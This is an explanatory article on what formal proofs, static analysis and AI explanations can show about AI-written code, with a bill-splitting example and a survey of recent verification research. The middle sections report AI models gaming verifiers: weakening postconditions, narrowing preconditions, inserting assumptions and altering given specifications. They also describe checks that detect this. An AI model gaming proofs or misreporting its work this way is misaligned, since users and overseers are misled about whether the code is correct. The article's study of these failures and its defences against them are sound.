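# What formal verification, static analysis and after-the-fact explanations can and cannot show about AI-written software

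## Three ways to trust a program you have not read

Formal verification, static analysis and plain-language explanation are three ways to learn something about a computer program without reading its code. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, checked step by step by a machine, to establish that a program meets a precisely stated requirement. Static analysis automatically examines code for faults without running it. An explanation describes in ordinary words what the code does or why it is written the way it is. Programmers have long used all three alongside reading the code. These methods matter more now that AI writes a large share of new software, because many people who rely on that software do not read its code, and some are unable to.

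Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for describing a program to an AI and accepting the result with little inspection. People now use it more loosely, for most programming by conversation. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes professionals who work this way from non-programmers. Professionals may be able to check the code when they choose to, but non-programmers who build apps on conversational platforms such as Bolt and Replit may have trouble spotting a security hole in their own product.

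### More code than anyone reads

Even professionals are not keeping up with the code AI writes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper also found that in open-source AI projects, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. This drop suggests that reviewers are paying less attention to each line, though it doesn't prove that they understand less, since a long routine change may need few comments.

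*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes Meta's engineers merged roughly doubled in length within a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that rise. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that even non-technical employees there would need half their work week just to read everything their AI agents produce.

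It is harder to say how much code goes entirely unread. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that AI agents had opened on GitHub. Of those with a recorded review, 59% had been reviewed only by AI. In projects that receive both agent and human pull requests, 29% of the agents' went without review, against 35% of the humans', so the lack of review is partly due to the projects rather than to who wrote the code. Review is also becoming more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 34% of repositories with agent-written pull requests merged every one of them unreviewed in May 2025, and that the share had fallen to 13% by February 2026. The experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*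 (2025) avoided pure vibe coding.

None of this helps someone who cannot read code. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders, a third of them non-developers, a third novices and a third professionals. All three groups largely agreed that AI-written code is useful but often fragile, and sometimes wrong while looking right. Around 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never check were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on fixing a fault because they could not understand the code. When the researchers asked what would make the code safer to trust, one request was for "clear explanations of what the code does, automatic error or bug warnings". After-the-fact explanations and static analysis are meant to provide these. Computer scientists have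 been arguing for the third method, machine-checked proof.

### A bill and a missing cent

Suppose a user asks an AI to "split the bill fairly" and gets back a function of one line:

`split(total, n) = n copies of (total div n)`

Here `total` is the bill in whole cents, `n` is the number of people, and `div` is whole-number division, which drops any remainder. Splitting $90 among three people gives $30 each, and the user is satisfied. But splitting 100 cents among three people gives 33 cents each, which adds up to 99, so one cent is lost. In general, the function loses the remainder from dividing `total` by `n`, which can be as much as `n` − 1 cents. If twelve people split a bill of $11.99, for example, they pay 99 cents each, which is 11 cents too little in total.

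Better arithmetic would not fix this design, because three equal shares in whole cents cannot add up to 100. Either somebody pays 34 cents or the group overpays. The user never noticed that the word "fairly" left a choice open, and the AI made that choice by dropping the cent. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap.

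The user, who cannot read the line of code, might ask for a proof. A proof needs a *specification*, which is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program must do. It usually consists of a *precondition*, which must hold of the inputs before the program runs, and a *postcondition*, which must hold of the result afterwards. Suppose the AI proposes the precondition that the total is not negative and there is at least one person, and the postcondition that any two shares are equal. A *proof* is then a chain of reasoning from the code to the postcondition that covers every allowed input and whose every step a machine can check. Here, all the entries in the list are copies of one number, so any two of them match, and a verifier, the tool that does the checking, accepts the proof. The shares are equal for every allowed bill, but the cent is still missing because the postcondition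 does not require the shares to add up to the total.

A scanner, as people often call a static analysis tool, would probably raise a different matter: if `n` is 0, the function divides by zero and may crash. Whether that warning is worth anything depends on code elsewhere in the app. If the app lets someone press the button before adding any guests, the scanner has found a real fault. If the app always insists on at least one guest, the warning is a *false positive*, a report of a fault that does not exist. The same scanner would most likely pass over the lost cent. Dropping a remainder is perfectly legal and often intended, and nothing in the line marks these numbers as money that has to add up. A real fault that a tool misses is a *false negative*, and as far as the person holding the bill is concerned the lost cent is one, even if the scanner's makers never set out to detect anything of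 the kind. (No automatic tool that always finishes can avoid both sorts of error on every program.)

Finally, the user might ask the AI what the function does. A typical answer would be that it divides the bill equally among everyone, so that the shares add up to the total. This is a *post-hoc explanation*, which the AI produces after the code. It is by far the easiest of the three to follow. It is also the only one that covers the total, but its claim about the total is false whenever the bill does not divide evenly. If the AI adds that it chose whole cents to avoid rounding errors, that is a separate claim that could also be false, since an explanation can be right about what the code does and wrong about why the AI wrote it that way.

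### What a guarantee contains

Underneath, every guarantee about a program has the same form:

*For all inputs satisfying P, under assumptions A, the result satisfies Q.*

The guarantee for a program *f* is that if *A* holds, then *P*(*x*) implies *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) for every input *x*. *P* is the precondition and *Q* is the postcondition. *A* is all the assumptions behind the guarantee: that the checking tool has no relevant bug, that the compiler correctly translates the code into machine instructions, and that the hardware carries them out. A method is *sound* if every guarantee it issues is true whenever its stated assumptions hold.

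Soundness is a guarantee only about the programs a method accepts. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, describe the advantage of proofs as "sound acceptance, not complete decision". Some correct programs never get a proof, because nobody finds one or because none exists in the logic being used, so a failed attempt at a proof is weak evidence of a fault. A clean report from a scanner guarantees that a kind of fault is absent only if the tool is built to catch every fault of that kind, and many tools are not. An explanation alone guarantees nothing, though it may contain a claim that someone could check.

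Any of the three letters can undermine a guarantee that looks fine from outside. In the bill example, the obvious problem is Q. If Q were "the shares add up to the total" instead of "any two shares are equal", no sound verifier would accept a proof, because the claim is false for 100 cents and three people. But P can cause the same problem less visibly. If the precondition also required the total to divide evenly by the number of people, the verifier could prove that the shares add up to the total. The theorem would be true, but anyone who saw only the label "verified: shares add up to the total" would take it to cover a bill of 100 cents split among three people, which P excludes.

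An old fault in binary search shows how a proof can depend on a false assumption. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding half the list, and repeating. To find the middle, it can add the lowest and highest positions and divide by two. This works if whole numbers can be any size, but computers commonly store them in a fixed amount of space, and on a very long list the sum no longer fits. Java's standard library contained this fault for nearly a decade, as Amrollahi and colleagues recount. Someone who assumed that whole numbers have no size limit could have proved the faulty line of code correct without making a mistake in the proof.

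It makes sense to ask who chose P, A and Q for any certificate, report or explanation. In the bill example, the user contributed only the word "fairly". The AI wrote the code and then proposed both the precondition and the postcondition, so it set the standard for its own work. The makers of the verifier, the compiler and the computer supplied most of A. The scanner's makers had already chosen its Q, such as no division by zero, for programs in general. In the explanation, the AI supplied Q again but left P and A unstated, and nobody checked anything.

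That is a poor division of labour, because only the user knows what the program is for. Lahiri makes the strong claim that a specification has no "oracle", or independent source of right answers, other than the user. Anyone who has eaten in a restaurant can answer "should the shares add up to exactly the bill?", but many of them could not answer "is this the right use of `div`?" The question has to be in plain language, because people who cannot read code cannot read formal specifications either, and for a function this small the specification is hardly easier to read than the code. It is much less clear how far the advantage of asking such questions extends to larger programs.

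### Why passing tests does not settle it

Most people skip all of this and run the program to see whether it works. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers, novices and professionals tended to agree that they judge AI-written code this way. Testing, which means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results, catches many faults. But unlike a proof, which covers every input that P allows, a test covers only the inputs somebody tried.

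Random testing often misses rare faults. If a program fails on a fraction ε of inputs, and a tester draws *k* inputs at random and independently, the chance that all *k* tests pass is (1 − ε)^*k*. In an example from Amrollahi and colleagues, a fault affects one input in 10,000, and the program still has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. A tester who deliberately picks awkward inputs can do much better, but only for the kinds of fault the tester thinks of. Even widely used tests can miss many faults. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a popular set of small programming exercises for AI models, roughly a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed.

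The lost cent, by contrast, is a common fault. With three people, two out of every three totals lose something, so a tester who tried five random bills and added up the shares each time would have about a 0.4% chance of missing it. But each test needs an expected result to compare against, so whoever writes the test also has to choose a Q. A tester who checked only that everyone pays the same could try a million bills without finding the fault.

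## How a program proof works and what proofs now cover

A proof can cover every possible bill because it works like school algebra, with letters in place of numbers. A few rules for rearranging symbols are enough to prove that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for every a and b, without trying any values. *Deductive verification*, the usual form of program proof, expresses the claim that code meets its specification as a formula of this kind and then proves it.

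### From code to a formula

The tool starts from the code and the specification. Suppose the user has now noticed the missing cent, so the postcondition is that the shares add up to the total. The precondition is still that `total` is at least 0 and `n` is at least 1. The tool works through the code and, wherever the postcondition mentions a result, substitutes the expression that the code computes for it. The function returns `n` copies of `total div n`, and `n` copies of a number add up to `n` times that number. The postcondition therefore becomes:

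*n* × (*total* div *n*) = *total*, for all *total* ≥ 0 and *n* ≥ 1

This is a *verification condition*, a mathematical statement whose truth would guarantee that the code meets its specification. It is false here because when the total is 100 and *n* is 3, the left side is 3 × 33 = 99, not 100.

The tool finds this by passing the condition to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that would make a formula false. If the solver finds some, it reports them as a counterexample, such as "100 cents among three people comes to 99", which the user can understand without reading any code. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, the verifier accepts the program. The solver may also run out of time, even on a correct program, especially when a formula multiplies one unknown by another, as this one does. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can settle every such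 formula about whole numbers.

### Repairing the bill splitter

The obvious fix is to add the leftover cents to people's shares, one cent each. If *q* is *total* div *n* and *r* is the remainder, *total* mod *n*, then the first *r* people pay *q* + 1 cents each and the other *n* − *r* people pay *q*. For 100 cents and three people, *q* is 33 and *r* is 1, so the shares are 34, 33 and 33. For $11.99 and twelve people, eleven pay $1.00 and one pays 99 cents.

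The new verification condition is:

*r* × (*q* + 1) + (*n* − *r*) × *q* = *total*

Multiplying out the left side gives *rq* + *r* + *nq* − *rq*. The two *rq* terms cancel, which leaves *nq* + *r*. That equals the total by the definition of division with remainder, so the condition holds for every total and every number of people that the precondition allows. The remainder is always smaller than *n*, so there are enough people to take the extra cents.

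The AI first proposed the postcondition that any two shares are equal. The repaired function no longer satisfies it, so a verifier would now reject it. Splitting 100 cents among three people is a counterexample. The function does satisfy a weaker postcondition, that no two shares differ by more than one cent, because every share is either *q* or *q* + 1.

The code would probably build the list of shares with a loop, which makes the proof harder. The tool cannot work through a loop by substitution alone when the number of rounds is not known in advance. It needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first round and stays true after each one. Here a suitable invariant is that, after the loop has dealt with *i* people, the amount handed out is *i* × *q* plus the smaller of *i* and *r*.

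The verifier first checks that the invariant holds at the start, when *i* and the amount are both 0. In each round the next person pays *q* + 1 if there are extra cents left and *q* otherwise, and the formula grows by the same amount, so the invariant still holds. When the loop finishes, *i* equals *n*, and since *r* is smaller than *n*, the amount is *nq* + *r*, which is the total. The verifier must also prove that the loop finishes, which follows because *i* goes up by one each round until it reaches *n*. This is proof by induction, so the same few lines cover four people or four million. Finding good invariants used to be slow, skilled human work.

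The same invariant also guards against the binary search fault, a sum too big for its storage space. In Dafny, an automatic verifier with its own programming language, ordinary whole numbers have no upper limit, so this fault cannot occur with them. Verus checks programs in Rust, whose numbers have fixed sizes, and it rejects any sum that might not fit. The invariant shows that the amount handed out never exceeds the total, so if the bill fits, every intermediate sum does too.

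### Solvers, kernels and searches up to a limit

With automatic verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, a person or an AI writes the code, the specification and hints such as invariants, and a solver completes the proof without showing its steps. This is quick when it works, but when the solver fails, the author may have little idea why and has to guess which extra hint would help.

A *proof assistant* such as Lean or Rocq asks for more. The author writes out the proof as a series of steps, and after each step the system shows what remains to be proved. A small program called the *kernel* then checks every step against fixed rules of logic. It makes no difference who found the proof or how. An AI can invent any number of false steps, and a working kernel will reject them all, so nobody has to trust the AI to trust the proof. (Kernels do occasionally have bugs of their own.)

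*Bounded checking* takes less work than either. The tool tries every case up to some limit and reports any failure. A computer could quickly run the bill splitter on every bill up to $1,000 and every group of up to 20 people, about two million cases. The original function would fail almost at once, and the repaired one would pass every case. Passing doesn't guarantee that the function works for a group of 21. But if the app refuses groups of more than 20 and bills over $1,000, the check covers every case the app allows and is as good as a proof.

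yamafaktory's *Formal*, a small tool built on Lean, has an example of such a complete search. It models a puzzle with two water jugs, which hold five and three units, and checks that neither ever holds more than it can. The tool explored everything reachable within ten moves and found 16 states, all of them fine. Every move in this puzzle leaves at least one jug completely full or empty, and there are only 16 ways for that to be so, which means the search had already seen every state there is. Most real programs have far too many states for this.

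### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Until recently, full proofs took too much work for most software. The proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 11 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote them in a collaboration with Theorem, a formal verification company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The seL4 proofs establish that the code does what its specification describes, while the new ones establish much less about each library, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

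All 123 libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of random or deliberately malformed inputs and checks for crashes. The inputs go through an *entry point*, a short piece of code that passes a string of bytes to part of the library.

Each fuzz test already contains a simple specification. For one input, the test passes if the program runs and exits normally. The project replaced "this input" with "every input under 64 MB" and asked Claude to prove the result. For each of 239 entry points, as EconoTimes describes it, the theorem is that the compiled program exits normally on any such input, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. (A memory-safety error is an attempt to use memory that the program should not touch, and attackers often exploit these. An assertion is a condition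 that a programmer has written into the code, which stops the program if it turns out to be false.)

In the notation of the previous section:

- *P*, the precondition, is that the input is smaller than 64 MB.
- *Q*, the postcondition, is that the program exits normally.
- *A*, the assumptions, include a mathematical model of the computer. In the model, a program with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory runs under Linux on a RISC-V processor, RISC-V being an open processor design.

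The 64 MB limit is part of the theorem's precondition and does not make the proof a form of bounded checking. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no search could try them all. Claude had to prove the theorem by reasoning that covers all of them together, as the algebra above covers every bill.

The proofs are very long because they are about compiled programs and have to follow individual machine instructions. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total in the title. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, puts the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions at about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a much larger figure for the project,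 a billion lines of Rocq. Rocq's kernel checks the proofs, so no one needs to read them in full, and no one will, but a person does need to read the theorem.

### Bugs, patches and missing targets

An attempt to prove that a program never crashes will fail if the program can crash, and the point where the proof gets stuck can reveal an input that triggers the fault. OpenNET reports that Claude used this method to find hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. Fuzzing is a form of random testing and can miss a rare fault for years. One of the bugs was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of the memory reserved for them.

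The bugs are probably the most convincing result for a sceptic, because anyone can confirm a crash by running the program. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for entry points whose code needed no changes, along with specifications for others that Claude could not prove. The headline figure of 239 is therefore a count of successes and does not give a success rate on its own. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies to the patched version and does not protect anyone still running the old one.

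EconoTimes also notes that the guarantee covers only the chosen entry points and does not show that the libraries are otherwise free of bugs. None of the 239 theorems covers a function that no fuzz test reaches. OpenNET adds that the model leaves out programs that do several things at once, programs that load parts of their code while running, and hardware faults.

Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors, so the compiled code on them differs from the RISC-V code in the proofs, even when both come from the same source. The x86 design is also harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what may be the first published proof that covers a complete Linux process running an ordinary 64-bit x86 program. Experts guided AI models through that work. Like the RISC-V proofs, this proof is about the compiled code, so nobody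 has to trust the compiler.

A proof that a program never crashes can also leave out most of what its user cares about. The original bill splitter would pass, provided there is always at least one person, because dropping a cent does not cause a crash. If its fuzz test had asserted that the shares add up to the total, the theorem would cover that too, and the proof attempt would fail. The value of each of the 239 theorems therefore depends partly on how much the original test asserted.

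### Proving more than the absence of crashes

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used the Google DeepMind system of that name to prove several security properties of libsignal, the code library behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. These include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after a break-in. Cryptographers usually establish these properties only for a design on paper, but these proofs link them to compiled, unmodified code.

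A person helps choose *Q* by guiding one AI agent in writing the specification. Other agents then write proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to read or take on trust. At one line for every 250 lines of proof, this greatly reduces the reading, though only for an expert. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proof covers a small program built around libsignal for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

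Sometimes a suitable specification already exists. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard. People wrote that standard long before the proof, so Claude did not decide what the code should do.

The programming language Python has no such standard. Nearly all Python code runs on a program called CPython, and Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that "Python" in practice means whatever CPython does. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. Before attempting any proof, the agents tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent, which had not written the copy, then had to approve the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, about 16% of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and supporting lemmas.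 The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

These theorems are about the Lean copies, whereas the Anthropic and DeepMind proofs are about compiled code. If a copy differs from the original in a rare case that the tests missed, the theorem is still true of the copy but may be false of Python. As evidence about the original, such a proof can be no more reliable than the tests that compare the copy with it.

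### Whose code the proofs cover

People wrote most of the code in these projects. Libraries such as libexpat and the foundations of CPython are much older than AI coding tools, and in the Anthropic project the AI contributed only patches to the libraries themselves. The results show that AI can prove things about code that humans wrote, often with years of testing behind it. This differs somewhat from proving things about an app that an AI has just written.

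In one part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python in Rust, and a proof in Verus that the interpreter follows a formal account of how CPython behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the interpreter and CPython. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases and that the differences were known edge cases. That leaves around 850 programs on which the two disagreed. The proof can still be correct, because it only shows that the interpreter follows the formal account, which may differ from CPython itself.

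AI models had a high success rate in another project, where they did not have to decide what to prove. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, they translated the 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq, into Lean and had to prove each translation correct. They succeeded on 97% of the statements without human help. A correct translation only has to match its source, so software generated every specification automatically from the Rocq original. Someone who asks for a fair way to split a bill has no original to match. The 97% therefore measures how well AI can prove a given statement, and is little evidence of how often it would choose the right statement to prove.

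Proof now takes little enough effort that people can try it casually. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Opus 5.5 to formalize the code of one of the company's developer tools. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, some of which depended on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a formal verification company, accept that the bugs were real. They argue that a run like this is very good at finding faults but does not yet show whether the code is correct, because the AI also chose the model of the code and the properties to prove. They think the hard part of verification has shifted from writing proofs to deciding what they should be about.

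## Proofs that are accepted but say little

The easiest thing to prove about a program is something that hardly restricts it. A verifier accepts a nearly empty specification as readily as a demanding one. The result is a *vacuous proof*, an accepted proof whose statement rules out little or no wrong behaviour. For example, a verifier would accept this bill splitter:

```
split(total, n)
  precondition:   total ≥ 0 and n ≥ 1
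  postcondition:  no share is negative
  return n copies of 0
```

The function charges everyone zero, whatever the bill. Zero is not negative, so the postcondition holds for every allowed input and the proof is correct. The original and repaired functions also meet this postcondition, so the label "verified" would not distinguish either of them from a function that ignores the bill.

### Ways to prove almost nothing

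If the author leaves out the postcondition, Dafny checks little more than that the program finishes without crashing. A 2023 article on Dafny's website gives the example of a binary search with no postcondition. Dafny proves that the search never looks outside the list, but someone could change it to return the wrong position every time and it would still verify. A postcondition that is true of every possible result has the same effect.

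A specification can also have a precondition that no input satisfies. Every program then meets the specification, because the guarantee covers no inputs. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the manual for a commercial verifier, gives an example of a rule that passes regardless of what the code does, because it requires a number to be both greater than 2 and less than 1.

Contradictions are harder to spot when they are spread over two pieces of code. In another of Dafny's examples, the specification of an unwritten search function requires the function to return a position strictly between a start and an end. The calling code then sets the start to 0 and the end to 1. No whole number lies strictly between them, so the specification cannot be met, and a verifier that assumes it is met can prove anything, including that a search for 43 finds 42.

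Finally, an author can tell the verifier to take a step for granted:

```
split(total, n)
  postcondition:  the shares add up to total
  shares = n copies of (total div n)
  assume the shares add up to total
  return shares
```

The verifier treats the assumption as true and accepts the program, although the postcondition is false for 100 cents and three people. Programmers legitimately use such assumptions as placeholders in unfinished proofs. The postcondition is the one the user wants, so reading only the specification would not reveal the problem. All of these tricks work even if the verifier has no bugs.

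*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification *strong* if its postcondition permits exactly one output for every allowed input, and *weak* if it permits more than one for some allowed input. "Any two shares are equal" is very weak. For 100 cents and three people, it permits giving each person 33 cents, nothing, or $50.

But a weak specification can be good enough. The repaired splitter's specification requires the shares to add up to the total and differ by at most one cent. This permits three outputs for the same bill, which differ only in who pays the extra cent, and the user may not care about that. A strong specification can also be wrong. "Every share is exactly `total div n`" permits only one output for that bill, and its shares add up to one cent less than the total.

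### Why an AI might write them

Training can push an AI model towards vacuous proofs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model rewarded whenever the verifier accepts its work can earn the reward by changing what has to be proved. It can weaken the postcondition, tighten the precondition to exclude difficult inputs, or insert an assumption. *SpecRL* (2026) notes that an empty specification that verifies can score higher than a meaningful one whose proof fails, so its training method gives no reward for the postcondition "true" or the precondition "false". Vacuous specifications also appear in training and test data. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in a synthetic set of Verus programs had preconditions and postconditions that were always true, which made the programs trivial to verify.

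*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems, includes one that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program but proved only that its result has two entries, so a program that always returned two zeros would have met the same specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a much more demanding specification, but the Verus verifier rejected its proof, so a count of accepted proofs would rank Claude's weaker specification higher.

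Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the code and the specification and asked only for a proof, and 36% of its failures came from changing the code or the specification. A user therefore needs to know which specification the final proof is about, though the changes don't show that the model intended to cheat.

### 99% accepted, 2% tied to a specification

The most direct measurement of the gap comes from Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*. They separate three measures that a single "verified" figure runs together:

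- *Acceptance*: the verifier accepts the program.
- *Binding*: at least one postcondition refers to a condition or function defined in a separate specification file.
- *Fidelity*: the specification matches what the user asked for.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all the code, making ten attempts (samples) at each problem. The Python problems came from HumanEval (164 problems), LeetCodeDataset (228) and LiveCodeBench v6 (1,055). The Rust problems came from MBPP-Rust (208) and VeriContest (687 of its problems).

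For the Python problems, the researchers rebuilt a system described in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025). It is designed for a user who never sees a formal specification or any Dafny code. The user describes a task in ordinary language, the AI writes a program in Dafny, and once the verifier accepts the program, Dafny's compiler translates it into Python.

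| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted samples with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted samples with a postcondition tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only about 31 of 1,625 had one tied to the specification. For most of the rest, Dafny proved little more than that the program finishes without crashing.

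Many of the programs were nevertheless correct. Of all samples, 92.6% passed HumanEval's original tests, but only 77.4% passed a larger set of tests for the same problems. So at least 355 of the programs that Dafny had accepted, more than a fifth, failed the larger set. Some may have failed because of the translation, since Li and colleagues had trouble getting Dafny's Python output to work with ordinary Python tests. Even so, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples, so a user could learn very little from its acceptance about which programs to trust.

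Vempaty and colleagues do not treat these results as a defect in the original system. The model followed the example in the original system's prompt, which has no postcondition and turns the user's sample answers into runtime checks. A prompt that asked for postconditions might have produced many more, so the 1.9% is not an estimate of how often AI-written proofs are meaningful in general. Li and colleagues also show a version of one task with a full postcondition, which requires the result to equal a mathematical definition of the answer.

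Binding is also a crude measure. If the AI wrote "the shares add up to the total" directly into the bill splitter, that postcondition would fail the binding test because it does not refer to the specification file. A postcondition that referred to a condition in that file would pass, even if the condition was always true. The 94.7% without any postcondition is therefore better evidence of empty proofs than the 98.1% that failed the binding test.

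### A maximum that is always zero

A program can satisfy both acceptance and binding and still be plainly wrong. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a function is supposed to return the largest number in a list:

```
MaxCorrect(nums, r):  r ≥ 0

maximum(nums)
  postcondition:  MaxCorrect(nums, result)
  return 0
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], the function returns 0 instead of 7. The verifier still accepts the proof because `MaxCorrect`, despite its name, only requires that the result not be negative. Substituting 0 for the result gives the verification condition 0 ≥ 0, which is true. The list does not appear in this condition, so the proof cannot depend on its contents.

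An adequate definition of a list's maximum requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list and to be in the list itself. For [5, 3, 7], a function could meet only the first requirement by returning 8, or only the second by returning 3.

In VCG, the researchers' own system, AI agents break a problem into components and write a specification, code and proof for each. VCG enforces binding by counting a component as verified only if at least one of its postconditions refers to the specification. In an internal audit before VCG had this rule, about 27% of the components that Dafny accepted would have failed it. For the two Rust benchmarks, a program counts as fully verified only if every component passes.

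Some fully verified programs still failed tests the AI had not seen, 124 of 1,080 (11.48%) on MBPP-Rust and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) on the VeriContest problems. The cause could be a poor specification, the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that connects a program to its tests, a time limit or a mistaken test. Vempaty and colleagues do not say how many failures each caused.

These failure rates could also understate how common poor specifications are, because a correct program can have a specification that requires almost nothing. The other 1,316 VeriContest programs passed every hidden test. The researchers ran the benchmark's own checks on those programs' specifications, and only 535 (40.7%) passed. Some of the remaining 781 may differ from the reference specifications in harmless ways, because the checks require an equivalent precondition and would reject a proof that covers more inputs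 than the problem asks for. Only about a third of all the fully verified programs passed both the hidden tests and the specification checks.

### Looking for signs of an empty proof

Software can easily detect some vacuous proofs. The binding test only looks for names in the postconditions, which takes less than a hundredth of a second per component. It catches a missing postcondition but accepts the `maximum` function above.

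Dafny can also report what a proof did not use. To prove a claim, its solver supposes the claim is false and looks for a contradiction with its assumptions. If the contradiction does not involve the claim, the assumptions must contradict one another, and Dafny can warn the author. For the binary search with no postcondition, a detailed log lists the return statements among the parts the proof did not need. The solver sometimes includes more facts in a contradiction than necessary, so Dafny can miss cases. The warning about contradictory assumptions also would not apply to the `maximum` function, whose assumptions are consistent.

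A system that starts from a trusted specification can check that the AI has not tampered with it. AxDafny, which Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, built to write verified Dafny programs, applies several checks to each attempt:

1. It compares the files to make sure that every original precondition and postcondition is still there.
2. It searches for commands that bypass the proof, such as `assume`.
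3. It runs the verifier.
4. It asks another AI model to look for subtler tricks, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

The comparison alone would not catch an *added* precondition, such as a requirement that the total divide evenly, because all the original text would still be there. The AI reviewer might notice it, but is not guaranteed to. Ma and colleagues use a stricter rule that requires the specification to match the original exactly. In their training method, a program that verifies only because the AI changed the specification scores lower than an honest but unfinished proof, and one that assumes what it should prove scores lower than no answer.

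All of this protects the specification that the AI received, but that specification may be poor. Breen and colleagues checked for poor specifications in their own benchmark of 250 problems. An AI reviewer flagged 14 that did not match the problem description, and the researchers corrected them. One required a list of chosen objects but allowed the same object to appear twice. The researchers also tried to verify programs that returned a constant or empty answer. None passed in the 234 cases where the test applied, so these specifications are at least not as weak as that of `maximum`.

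Even a good specification of the answer can leave out something that matters to the user. AxDafny verified 127 programs for the easy and medium problems. When Breen and colleagues ran them on the original competition tests, 38 passed and 89 ran out of time or memory. None gave a wrong answer, which suggests that the specifications described the answers well. But they set no limit on running time, so a program could meet its specification and still be too slow to use. Part of the slowness came from translating Dafny into Python.

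### Running the postcondition

A more direct test is to check whether the postcondition accepts particular right answers and rejects particular wrong ones. When 100 cents are split among three people, "any two shares are equal" fails both ways, because it accepts 33, 33, 33 and rejects 34, 33, 33. `MaxCorrect` accepts 0 as the maximum of [5, 3, 7], and that one wrong answer is enough to show that it is too weak.

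*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had used this idea on 189 small problems. One problem is to remove the third entry from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], which should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. Each wrong answer tests a different part of the postcondition: [1, 2, 4] is too short, [2, 2, 4, 5] changes an entry before the removed one, and [1, 2, 4, 4] changes an entry after it.

Xie and colleagues automated the method for VeriContest with Post2Exe, a tool that turns a postcondition into a program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. They produced correct answers by running verified programs. To get wrong ones, they had an AI write subtly broken versions of each program, made small mechanical changes to the code, and altered correct answers directly. A typical problem has about 270 correct answers and 2,600 wrong ones.

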